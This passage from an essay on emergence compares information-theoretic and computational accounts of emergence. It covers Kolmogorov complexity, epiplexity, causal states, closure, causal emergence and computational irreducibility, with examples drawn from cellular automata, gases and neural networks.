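The first constant allows for differences between equivalent ways of measuring information, the second for errors of observation, and the third for the information that the observer needs to process what it knows. None of them may depend on the observed system. The inequality therefore means that the observer lacks more information than the three constants allow for.

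This kind of emergence is relative because the shortage is finite. Once an observer adds the missing bits to their theory, the behaviour is no longer emergent for them. In Abrahão and Zenil's example from arithmetic, an observer with only the standard Peano axioms can't prove that those axioms are consistent, but can do so at once after adding their consistency as an axiom.

Asymptotically observer-independent emergence is much more demanding. It requires that, for every observer, observation time and choice of the constants, there is a moment after which the inequality always holds. Any theory of such a system eventually fails, though it may work for a while.

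The central bound excludes a great many systems. An observer that has the rule and starting state of Rule 30, and runs for as long as the automaton does, is never short of more than a fixed number of bits. Abrahão and Zenil prove more generally that if some observer can keep up with a system, the complexity of the system's history grows no faster than the logarithm of the elapsed time. When a closed, computable system has a finite start, the complexity of its history never grows faster than that, so the system can't be emergent for all observers. Their own two examples of systems that are emergent for all observers must therefore get information from somewhere else.

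One example is Chaitin's model of evolution, in which the organism is a single program. Mutations are randomly generated programs that rewrite it, and a mutant replaces its predecessor if it is fitter. After t mutations, the expected complexity of the organism's output is at least on the order of the cube root of t. The cube root grows much faster than the base-two logarithm (for a trillion mutations, they are 10,000 and about 40), so the output's complexity exceeds what any fixed theory can account for, with a probability that approaches 1.

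The other example is a network whose nodes are random programs that pass their results to one another. As the network grows, the average node's output contains more and more information beyond what the same node would produce alone.

Both models get their new information from random draws. A complete model of the organism would include its outside inputs, and a short program could rebuild the organism by applying a list of the successful mutations in order. A complete model of the network would likewise include the program at every node, so the information a node receives from its neighbours is new to the node but not to the model. Abrahão and Zenil have shown that no finite theory can account for all of an endless supply of random bits. This limits observers, but it doesn't amount to irreducible novelty.

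They avoid classifying the result as weak, intermediate or strong emergence. One reason is that an observer with an oracle, a source of answers that no program could compute, might still predict both systems. They hold that an oracle for the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, would be enough. This seems doubtful if the mutations are truly random. With a given oracle, programs can compute only as many sequences as there are programs, which is a vanishing share of all possible sequences. Coin tosses will almost certainly produce a sequence outside that share, so the oracle would have to contain the mutations themselves.

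Abrahão and Zenil's claim that observer-dependent emergence is equivalent to Bedau's weak emergence is also hard to accept. An observer who knows the rules of the Game of Life and the five cells of the R pentomino has enough information to work out when the pattern stops growing, but must simulate 1,103 steps to do so. Bedau counts this as weak emergence for every observer, but for this one the inequality fails as soon as the allowance for processing covers a short simulation program. Abrahão and Zenil object that another observer's theory might already contain the answer, making simulation unnecessary, but it could contain the answer only because somebody had run the game.

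### Patterns at several levels of detail

The shortest program for a string doesn't separate what is regular about the string from what is accidental. Bédard and Bergeron do separate them, and they look for emergence in the regular part. For them, a model of the string x is a finite set S that contains x. Describing x through the model takes K(S) bits to list the set and log₂|S| bits to say which member is x. The set of all strings as long as x is simple, but it leaves nearly everything to the second part of the description. The set that contains only x leaves nothing to the second part, but it is as complex as x itself. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the best compromise for each limit α on the complexity of the model:

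$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Adding one bit to the model can always halve the set, because that bit can give another binary digit of x's position in the list. The function therefore falls by roughly one bit for each bit added, even if the model captures nothing interesting. A much steeper drop means that the model has captured a regularity. Bédard and Bergeron define emergence as several such drops. The corresponding models need not be nested, so coarse-graining is only a special case of moving from one to the next.

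Their toy example is a gas of particles that move on a square grid, bounce off the walls and pass through one another. The record shows how many particles are on each square at each step, with one 0 for every square and one 1 for every particle. For 1,000 particles on a 100 × 100 grid over 1,000 steps, the record is 11 million bits long. A short program that contains the laws of motion can list every possible history of this gas. Each particle starts on one of 10,000 squares and moves in one of four directions, so picking out the actual history takes at most about 15,300 bits.

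Suppose also that the programmer chose the starting state with a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a small number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. A model that includes the generator needs perhaps a thousand more bits, but then only the seed is left to specify, which might take 32 bits. The more complex model explains a starting state that looked arbitrary in the simpler one. However, Bédard and Bergeron can draw only upper limits for the curve, because the structure function, like K, is uncomputable.

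Their account is objective once the data are fixed, and it describes layered structure better than a single number could. But it misses the standard examples of emergence. The millionth row of Rule 30 has a complexity of about 20 bits plus constants. The definition ignores differences on the order of the logarithm of the string's length, which is about 21 bits for this row, so the curve can't show several drops. For a long run of the Game of Life from a random start, the curve drops just once, because the set of all histories that obey the rule has a short program and only the starting cells, which are random, remain to be specified. Gliders don't change the curve, because a program with unlimited time can compute the history without referring to them.

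Bédard and Bergeron acknowledge another difficulty with unlimited time. In long strings, the models at late drops come from programs that run for about as long as any halting program of their length can. Such running times grow faster than any computable function, and the universe, at 14 billion years old, seems too young for them. They suggest that natural systems may have only relatively shallow models.

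### Simple and complicated maps

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Sean Carroll and Achyth Parola instead apply compressibility to the map that turns a micro state into a macro state, asking how complex that map is. For any derivable kind of emergence, applying the map now and letting the macro state evolve has to give, at least approximately, the same result as letting the micro state evolve and then applying the map. Their classification has five categories.

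| Type | Relation between the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The map agrees with the passage of time, and the micro level has no division into parts | Classical motion from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Macro parts consist of local groups of micro parts, and the map is simple | A fluid from molecules |
| 1b, incompressible | Macro parts consist of local groups of micro parts, and the map is complex | Gliders in the Game of Life |
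| 2, nonlocal | Macro entities, or their interactions, involve scattered micro parts | A treaty between states |
| 3, augmented | The macro level has variables that the micro state does not determine | None established, but some theories of consciousness propose it |

The density of a fluid has a simple formula, the number of molecules in a small volume times the mass of each, divided by the volume. But a definition of a glider can't be much more compact than a list of its cells. Carroll and Parola use this contrast to replace talk of surprise with an objective feature of the map. They accept that the difference is a matter of degree and that nobody can compute compressibility in general.

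The contrast between fluids and gliders doesn't separate computational from irreducible emergence, since both follow from a complete model. The term "incompressible" may also mislead. A glider fits into a square of nine cells and cycles through four shapes, so listing the shapes takes about 36 bits. A short program could find gliders without a list by searching for patterns that reappear elsewhere after some number of steps. This search would take far longer than consulting a list, so a full catalogue of such patterns may look incompressible mainly to someone with limited computing time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* describes type 1b as hard to predict from the rules, but that differs from being incompressible, because a system could have a complicated map and still be easy to run forward.

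Only type 3 would be irreducible. A single micro state could correspond to several macro states, and the extra variables would influence the parts only in certain large arrangements. For example, electrons in a brain might not behave as they do in a particle accelerator. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect this, but their proposal suggests testing for it by comparing how the parts behave inside the large system with what the micro theory predicts. This test does not use compressibility. A failed prediction would not establish type 3, because the micro theory might only have left out a nonlocal interaction, which would be type 2.

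### Observers with limited time

Kolmogorov complexity misses what is difficult about Rule 30 and the R pentomino because it lets programs run for any length of time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* sets a limit T on running time. Its programs assign a probability to every possible outcome instead of printing the data. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. Among the programs that run within the limit, let P\* be the one that minimises

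$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

which is the length of the program plus the average cost of the data X. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The average cost that remains is the time-bounded entropy, which such an observer can only treat as noise.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The time limit changes how much information pseudorandom data contain for an observer. Suppose a strong generator stretches a seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so the data contain only 256 bits of information beyond the short generator program. The paper proves that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, such data have entropy close to their full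 length and epiplexity close to a constant. The proof assumes that strong generators exist, which nobody has proved. If they do, a deterministic calculation can create information for an observer with limited time, which the bound on K rules out for an observer with unlimited time.

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and their colleagues tested these ideas on three elementary cellular automata. They generated random rows of 64 cells, ran each row for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of data, tokens being the units that language models process. All three tasks are equally trivial in terms of K, because a short program containing the eight bits of the rule and the number 48 can compute the last row from the first.

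The team estimated epiplexity from how the models' loss fell during training. A model's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data. Adding up how far the loss is above its final value throughout training gives a rough measure of how much the model has learned. The total is small both for a model that never improves and for one that learns everything almost immediately. A stricter method, in which one model learns from another's output, usually gives lower estimates but ranks the data in much the same way.

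| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Falls slowly and keeps falling with more computing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals have cancelled out, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 54 produces the particles that Crutchfield described, and a model can learn a lot about its behaviour without being able to predict every cell.

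The result for Rule 30 depends on the number of steps. When the rule ran for only 8 steps, the models learned to predict the outcome as well as is theoretically possible, but they always fell short when they had to work backwards from the outcome to the starting row. So whether Rule 30 is random to a learner depends on the kind of learner, how much computation it can use, and how far ahead it has to predict.

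In another experiment, the team ran Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid a few cells of the starting row. The models could still reach the best possible loss, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were trying every possible value of those cells. Epiplexity also rose as long as only a few cells were hidden. The program that generated the data contains no procedure for reconstructing hidden cells, so the models had to learn something that was not in it.

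The most direct test of emergence used Rule 54 again. One model had to predict the final row directly, while a "looped" model could write out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity at first rose with its compute budget. Beyond a certain budget, the looped model suddenly did better, and both epiplexity and total description length dropped sharply. The team thinks this is probably because the looped model had learned the short rule and was simply running it.

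This fits the definition of emergence in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which compares a weaker observer with a stronger one. Both need the same amount of structure, up to a constant, to predict a single step, but the weaker observer needs more to predict many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the system gets larger. The team has not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and an experiment on rows of limited size can't show that the difference grows without limit.

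A particle in Rule 54 crosses the row whether or not anyone needs it for a prediction, and a filter can pick it out however much computation an observer has available, so it would be too strong to say that particles exist only for bounded observers. But the observer's computing limits do affect whether the best description within those limits includes particles. The experiment also doesn't quite establish that the direct model had learned about particles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned without identifying that structure, so the model may have found other regularities.

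A time limit also makes it harder to recognise irreducible novelty. For the models, Rule 30's output at 48 steps had high entropy and almost no structure, as coin tosses would have, even though an eight-bit rule determines every cell. If strong pseudorandom generators exist, no observer limited to polynomial time can reliably tell their output from real coin tosses. To such an observer, a pattern that takes too much computation to derive can look exactly like one that cannot be derived at all.

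## How can one tell that a system uses its own patterns?

Emergence is intrinsic in Crutchfield's functional sense only if the system itself uses the pattern, as traders use a price. Unlike traders, cells and molecules can't explain what they are doing. An investigator therefore needs a way to find patterns without knowing beforehand what to look for, and then evidence that the system depends on them.

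### Causal states

Suppose a device prints an endless string of 0s and 1s, and we want to predict what comes next. Crutchfield's method, computational mechanics, groups together all the pasts that leave us with the same expectations. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if every possible future is equally likely after either of them:

$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \iff P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}') \text{ for every future}$$

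Knowing the causal state is then as good for prediction as knowing the whole past. An epsilon-machine consists of the causal states, the probabilities of moving between them and the symbol printed on each move. The "epsilon" refers to the limited accuracy of the measurements used to build it.

The golden mean process is a simple example. It produces a sequence of 0s and 1s that never has two 0s in a row. In the fair-coin version, a toss decides the symbol after each 1, and the symbol after each 0 is always 1. For strings of one, two, three and four symbols, there are 2, 3, 5 and 8 allowed strings, respectively. These are Fibonacci numbers, and the ratio between neighbouring ones approaches the golden mean, about 1.618.

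The pasts 0110101 and 111 look different, but both end in 1, so in both cases the coin decides what comes next. Every past that ends in 0 leads to a certain 1. The infinitely many possible pasts therefore reduce to two causal states:

| Causal state | Pasts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A | All that end in 1 | Prints 1 and stays in A, or prints 0 and moves to B, with equal probability |
| B | All that end in 0 | Prints 1 and moves to A |

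The process enters B on half of its steps from A and always leaves at once, so it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. Statistical complexity is the average number of bits needed to record the current state:

$$C = \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(s)} = \frac{2}{3}\log_2\frac{3}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\log_2 3 \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

This is the memory needed for the best possible prediction. Some unpredictability remains, because the coin decides two thirds of the symbols. The entropy rate, the average new information per symbol, is therefore about 0.67 bits.

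A series of fair coin tosses has only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones, so its statistical complexity is zero. Its Kolmogorov complexity, however, is almost the maximum. An endless string of 1s also has one causal state, while a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has two, so recording its current state takes one bit. Statistical complexity thus measures structure and leaves out randomness, much as epiplexity does for observers with limited computing time.

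### When the model keeps growing

Sometimes the epsilon-machine gains states every time the investigator looks at longer stretches of data. Crutchfield's remedy is "innovation", which means switching to a richer class of models.

He illustrates it with the logistic map, a standard model of how simple equations become chaotic:

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$$

The instrument records only whether x is above or below one half. As r increases, x settles into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight. The doublings get closer together, and infinitely many have occurred by r ≈ 3.57, where chaos begins. At that point, Crutchfield reconstructed a machine with 47 states. Longer stretches of data gave larger machines, with no sign of a limit.

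Many of the 47 states formed chains in which each state had only one possible successor. Crutchfield replaced each chain with the string of symbols it produces, and the remaining states turned out to have a regular arrangement. From this he worked out a rule for two registers, A and B, each of which holds a string. At every stage, A becomes two copies of the old B, and B becomes the old B followed by the old A:

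| Stage | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

A short rule, which doubles B and then flips its last symbol, replaces an infinite list of states. Crutchfield also describes an equivalent machine that produces one symbol at a time and keeps its memory in a nested stack, where only the top item is accessible. The map at the onset of chaos therefore does more than any machine with finite memory could, but less than a general-purpose computer.

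Crutchfield argues that an observer should innovate when the model is about to outgrow the observer's capacity. An observer who never innovates will always mistake some regularity for noise. Grouping states is a mechanical part of the procedure, but someone still has to notice that registers or a stack would help, and Crutchfield concedes that an element of "undetermined discovery" remains.

All of this innovation happens in the observer. The logistic map has an unlimited memory in Crutchfield's sense, yet nothing in it responds to the strings it produces. Crutchfield uses "intrinsic computation" to mean the storing and processing of information in a system's dynamics, whether or not the result is useful to anyone. Intrinsic emergence requires more than this, despite the shared adjective, and a high statistical complexity is not evidence that a system uses its own patterns.

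### Particles that find the majority

In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das studied automata that were given a task. Each automaton was a ring of cells that started as a random mixture of black and white. If more than half of the cells started black, all of them had to turn black, and otherwise all had to turn white. They had twice as many steps as there were cells to do this.

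An ordinary computer would count the black cells, but here each cell responds only to itself and its three nearest neighbours on either side, so no cell receives the total. The obvious rule, in which every cell copies the majority among those seven cells, never succeeded in the team's tests. It produces solid blocks of black and white, and the borders between them stop moving. Mathematicians have also proved that no rule with two colours and a fixed neighbourhood gives the right answer for every starting row of every length.

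Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to try. The team searched with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It began with 100 random rules and scored each on 100 starting rows of 149 cells. It kept the best 20 rules, spliced pairs of them together to make 80 new ones, and flipped a few entries at random. The run ended after 100 generations. A rule's score counted only the rows in which every cell finished with the right colour, not the patterns that formed along the way.

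The team did this 300 times. In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every row. In 280 runs, the rules turned everything one colour unless the row contained a large enough block of the other colour, in which case that block spread. A block of eight white cells is more likely in a mostly white row, but a very long row will probably contain one whatever its majority colour. The remaining nine runs produced rules with moving particles. The table gives the accuracy of four rules on random rows, which are hard because they usually have nearly equal numbers of black and white cells.

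| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer almost every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expanding blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Particles, more accurate rule | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Particles, less accurate rule | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

Under the more accurate particle rule, the row soon settles into black and white blocks. A border with black on its left and white on its right stays where it is. At a border with white on its left and black on its right, a checkerboard region forms and grows by one cell per step in both directions.

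Suppose the ring of 149 cells has settled into a white block of 80 cells and a black block of 69. The checkerboard advances into both at one cell per step, so after 69 steps the black block is gone and 11 white cells are left. The checkerboard's edge collides with the far end of the black block and produces a new border, which moves back through the checkerboard at three cells per step and leaves white behind it. The checkerboard's other edge is 138 cells ahead and still moving away at one cell per step, so the new border catches it after another 69 steps. At about step 138 the whole ring is white, which is the right answer.

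The moving borders are the particles. The time a particle takes to cross a block depends on the block's length, and a collision shows which of two blocks was shorter. This description also explains the automaton's errors. In the less accurate rule, the two edges of the growing region approach their targets at different speeds, so in one run a black block of 85 cells lost to a white block of 64. That fault would have been hard to find by reading the rule's 128 entries.

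To find out whether the checkerboard mattered, the team examined the ancestors of the more accurate rule. Checkerboards first appeared in generation 8. Two entries in the rule keep a checkerboard going, and both apply only where seven neighbouring cells alternate in colour. Changing these entries in the generation 8 rule did not affect its accuracy, but suppressing the checkerboard in a descendant from generation 17 lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. Since guessing would give 50%, the descendant lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

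This is good evidence that the later automaton uses the checkerboard and the earlier one does not, even though the pattern occurs in both. Biologists call such a change, in which a trait that had no function acquires one, an exaptation. Probably no one could have told the two cases apart just by watching.

The team, with Wim Hordijk, also built simplified models that contained only the particles, their speeds and the results of their collisions. For the final rule, the model predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, which matched the measured value. For an ancestor from generation 18, it predicted 74.7%, but the actual accuracy was 69.1%, because that rule also produces a long-lived region that the model left out. The particles thus account for most of what these automata achieve.

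### Macro levels that run by themselves

When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) asked when a natural system has a macro level that is independent of its details in this way.

Let X be the micro process and Z a coarse-graining of it. Like any other process, Z has an epsilon-machine, which predicts its future from its own past. Rosas and colleagues add an "upsilon-machine", which predicts the future of Z from the past of X, so its states separate micro pasts only where the difference matters to the macro level. They then define three kinds of closure:

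- **Informational closure**: the micro past predicts the macro future no better than the macro past does. In symbols, I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another.
- **Causal closure**: the epsilon-machine and the upsilon-machine of Z have matching states, so every micro difference that matters to the macro future is also visible at the macro level.
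- **Computational closure**: merging states of the micro epsilon-machine yields the macro epsilon-machine.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the macro state depends only on the present micro state, these two closures also guarantee computational closure. Computational closure does not guarantee the other two, because a machine made by merging states can be consistent and still leave out micro details that would have improved its predictions.

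One of their case studies is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The macro state is the number of molecules on the left. If 30 of 40 molecules are there, the number falls by one with probability 0.75q and rises by one with probability 0.25q, whichever 30 they are. The number is therefore closed in all three senses, and we can simulate it exactly with 41 macro states instead of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) micro states.

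But no molecule responds to that number. The point is clearer in another of their examples, the cellular automaton Rule 150, in which a cell becomes black if an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Each black cell therefore affects three cells in the next row, and since three is odd, the parity of the row (whether it has an odd or even number of black cells) never changes. Rosas and colleagues show that parity is closed and count it as a non-trivial computation that stores one bit. Yet each cell follows the same local rule whatever the parity is, and nothing else in the automaton reads the stored bit.

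A pattern can therefore be closed without the system using it, and a system may use a pattern that is not exactly closed. The particle models of the density automata are only approximate, but suppressing the checkerboard still harmed the automata's performance.

The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, comes closer to a system that uses its macro level. Its neurons are either on (1) or off (−1), and the strengths of their connections encode a few stored patterns. The macro state is the set of overlaps between the present activity and each stored pattern. An overlap is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated pattern. The input to neuron j turns out to be

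$$h_j = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$$

where p is the value of neuron j in pattern μ and Z is the overlap with that pattern. For a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, five numbers determine the probabilities for every neuron's next state. The overlaps are closed, like the number of molecules in the gas, but here every neuron responds to them. They affect what the parts do, much as a price does. One difference from Crutchfield's market is that someone chose the patterns and set the connections to match.

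Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure, as they define it, supports conclusions about interventions only if the investigator observes the whole system and its probabilities stay the same under intervention. Otherwise, it supports conclusions only about prediction. They also note that the epsilon-machine of a large system is difficult to estimate from data.

### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel compares levels by the strength of their causes. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) sets out an early version of his theory, in which a macro model can be more informative about causes than the full micro model. The measure was effective information, which is the number of bits the outcome gives about the starting state when the system is put in each of its states equally often. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) replaces this with determinism plus specificity, minus 1. Determinism is high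 if each state leads reliably to one successor, and specificity is high if different states have different effects. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and at each step the system jumps at random to a state in its current group. Two of the three bits needed to name the next state are random, so determinism is 1/3. Specificity is 1, so the micro score is also 1/3. If each group is merged into one macro state, determinism and specificity are both 1, and so is the score. The macro level therefore gains 2/3 under the new theory, but it gained nothing under the old one because effective information is one bit at both levels.

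The main criticism is that the result depends on the analyst's choices. Treating all states as equally likely interventions has no obvious justification, and the choice of coarse-graining can produce a high score by itself. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) points out that a coarse-graining can discard nearly all the information and leave a macro level that simply copies itself, which scores well but is not emergent. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work addresses this by also requiring the macro states to predict the micro states with a set accuracy. On the objection to equally likely interventions, Hoel replies that gains also appear with other distributions, including the observed one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports gains for more than a dozen measures. His new theory still requires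 the analyst to choose a path of successive coarse-grainings, although he gives a procedure for finding one.

Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that the system uses its patterns. Nothing in the eight-state system responds to which group the system is in. Hoel similarly objects that closure identifies valid compressions but doesn't measure what the macro level adds. His own measure shows that macro states can be more reliable causes and effects than micro states, but a state may be a reliable cause without having a function in the system.

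### Brains and neural networks

Researchers have already applied these measures widely. *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes how Klein and colleagues used Hoel's approach on the protein networks of more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. Studies of neural networks more often use measures that compare a whole with its parts. One of them, called Ψ, comes from *Reconciling emergences* (2020):

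$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(Y_t^i; V_{t+1})$$

V is a macro feature and the Yⁱ are the parts. Ψ is positive if V predicts its own future better than the parts do, even when their separate contributions are added up.

Rule 150 shows why a positive Ψ is not evidence that a system uses a feature. If the starting row is random, the colour of any one cell gives no information about the parity of the row, but the present parity determines the next parity. Ψ is therefore one bit, the maximum for a two-valued feature, although the automaton makes no use of its parity. Ψ can also miss real structure. If 64 neurons all carry the same tenth of a bit about the feature's future, the formula subtracts that tenth 64 times. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that Ψ can be negative in large systems, so it compares values over the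 course of training instead of relying on the sign.

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for a connection with success. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, on six tasks ranging from balancing a pole to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft. For each task, they trained every combination of two learning algorithms and two network designs ten times. At 21 points in each run, they froze the network and recorded the activity of a layer of 64 neurons over ten test episodes, for 50,400 episodes in all.

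Their measure of causal emergence adds the information the whole layer provides about the future of its parts to the information it provides about its own future, counting only what the separate parts don't provide. Values from early in training predicted the final reward better than a set of standard measures of network activity did. Causal emergence also tended to change in the direction of higher reward over the long run, though not from one moment to the next. In earlier work with a colleague, Pigozzi and Levin found that it rose in simulated gene networks after conditioning. They also cite 2023 work in which the same measure was lower in patients with brain injuries than in healthy people.

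These correlations are interesting, but the calculation is heavily simplified. Comparing all possible groups of 64 neurons would take far too long, so Pigozzi and Levin split the layer in two and analysed the average activity of each half, which reduces the "whole" to a pair of numbers. They also assumed that activity follows a bell curve, but about 29% of the neurons failed a test for this even after they transformed the data to fit. Hoel objects more generally to measures of this kind because mutual information depends on how varied the recorded data happen to be, not only on the mechanism.

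The study also lacks an equivalent of the checkerboard test. Successful agents might depend on the integrated activity, or the activity might be a by-product of whatever makes them successful. One could try to disrupt the coordination between neurons while keeping each neuron's activity statistically the same, and see whether the reward falls. Pigozzi and Levin mention interventions only as something they hope for in the future.

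### What the analyst decides

Every method leaves some choices to the person who applies it. Crutchfield chose to divide the logistic map's values at one half, and in the density automata most of the regular regions were visible before any formal analysis. To test for closure, someone has to propose a coarse-graining. A system with five states has 52 possible coarse-grainings and one with ten states has 115,975, so nobody can check them all for a large system, though Rosas and colleagues suggest using existing algorithms to search for suitable ones. These choices affect which patterns an investigator finds, but a second investigator can repeat the work with different settings and see whether the result holds.

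Whether a system uses a pattern also depends on the task, because a pattern is useful only for something. Crutchfield and colleagues chose the density task themselves. If they had rewarded automata for keeping black and white blocks apart, the same particles would have been a defect. Given the task, though, the effect of removing the checkerboard was measured rather than interpreted. In living things, survival and reproduction can serve as the task without anyone choosing it. The gas and Rule 150 have no such standard, so any claim that they use their macro states would be an observer's interpretation.

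It also matters whether individual parts use the pattern or only the whole system does. In a market or a Hopfield network, individual parts respond to the macro quantity. In the density automaton, no cell responds to anything more than three cells away, and only the row as a whole depends on the particles.

The same distinction applies to flocking birds. An experimenter could show a bird a simulated flock, keeping its nearest neighbours the same while changing the shape of the rest. If the bird flew on as before, it would not be responding to the shape. The flock might still depend on its shape as the automaton depends on its checkerboard, for instance if hawks caught more birds whenever the shape failed to form. Testing that would mean changing how the birds respond to one another, which might also make them collide. The team could change two entries in the automaton that matter only inside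 a checkerboard, but it is hard to think of an equally precise change to a bird.

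## Is a system without shortcuts therefore unpredictable?

Crutchfield and colleagues tracked the particles in their density automaton, rather than its individual cells, to predict how often it would find the majority. Stephen Wolfram influentially argued that theory should rarely succeed in this way once a system's behaviour is complicated.

### From irreducibility to the limits of theory

Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that no method can always work out what a universal system will do in far fewer steps than the system itself takes. A universal system can run any program, so it could run that method and would then have to be faster than itself, which is impossible. Wolfram also expects universality to be common, because his Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations.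 He concludes that practically all behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that it has no shortcut, unless it is as simple as a repeating or nested pattern.

Since a formula is a shortcut, Wolfram concludes that wherever a system is irreducible, "the usual methods of traditional theoretical science will not work". He suspects that scientists overlooked this because they mostly studied phenomena simple enough for their methods. On Wolfram Science, the book's website, he suggests that the steps in a train of thought probably follow definite rules but that their outcome may be irreducible, which would explain why human behaviour seems to follow no obvious laws.

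However, Wolfram accepts that traditional theory can handle any reducible aspects of a system, and that nobody knows in advance how far these extend. This is a large concession, because the reducible aspects may be the ones people want to predict.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld look for such aspects. They object that the pessimistic conclusion assumes that predictions must be infinitely precise. Physicists rarely need such precision, and their models are usually correct only down to a certain scale. Sornette and Osorio, in *Prediction* (2010), give the example of the air in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules beyond a few collisions, but the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of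 gas.

### Project first or run first

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested their idea on the 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a projection, P, to turn each block into a single cell of a coarser row. They then looked for a rule B for the coarser row that satisfies

$$P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) \quad \text{for every starting row } x$$

where Aᴺ stands for N steps of the original rule A. In words, running the original automaton for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running B for one step. This is the commuting condition. If it holds for every row, it also holds after 2N steps, 3N steps and so on, so anyone interested only in the coarse row can forget the original one after the first projection. The coarse row has N times fewer cells and needs N times fewer steps, so simulating it takes 1/N² of the work.

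An influence can travel at most N cells in N steps, so it reaches no further than the neighbouring block. B can therefore also be a nearest-neighbour rule, and a computer can check the condition by trying all 2³ᴺ arrangements of three blocks. The condition is a strict form of the closure that Rosas and colleagues studied, because it allows no hidden detail to affect the future of the coarse row.

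The difficulty is finding a suitable projection. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ possible states, and a projection turns each state black or white. Excluding the two projections that turn every state the same colour, there are 14 for blocks of two cells, 254 for three, 65,534 for four and over four billion for five.

### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 produces seemingly random behaviour:

| Left, middle and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
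|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell at the next step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and treated a block as black only if all three cells were black. To find the coarse rule, we need to know which starting rows produce an all-black block three steps later.

Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Each black cell came from 111, 100 or 001, and the patterns for neighbouring cells overlap by two cells. If the left cell came from 001, the middle cell's pattern would start with 01, and no pattern starting with 01 produces a black cell. If the left cell came from 100, the middle cell's pattern would start with 00 and so be 001, but then the right cell's pattern would start with 01. The left cell therefore came from 111, which forces 111 for the other two. By the same reasoning,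 five black cells in a row can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

Nine cells make three blocks. A block will be solid black after three steps if and only if it and both its neighbours are solid black now. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

Rule 128 has a shortcut, because every black region loses one cell at each end per step. A block in Rule 146 will therefore be solid black after 300 steps exactly when the 603 cells centred on it are all black at the start. We can check those cells without running either rule, even if Rule 146 is irreducible.

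The prediction is exact but narrow. In a random starting row, the chance that a given block is solid black is 1/8. After three steps it is 1/512, and after six it is 1/32,768. The coarse row soon becomes almost entirely white, while the original row keeps changing in a complicated way. Rule 146 differs from Rule 18 only in its entry for 111, so once no runs of three black cells remain, the two rules behave identically. From then on, the white coarse row gives no information about how the pattern develops.

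### Relevant and irrelevant detail

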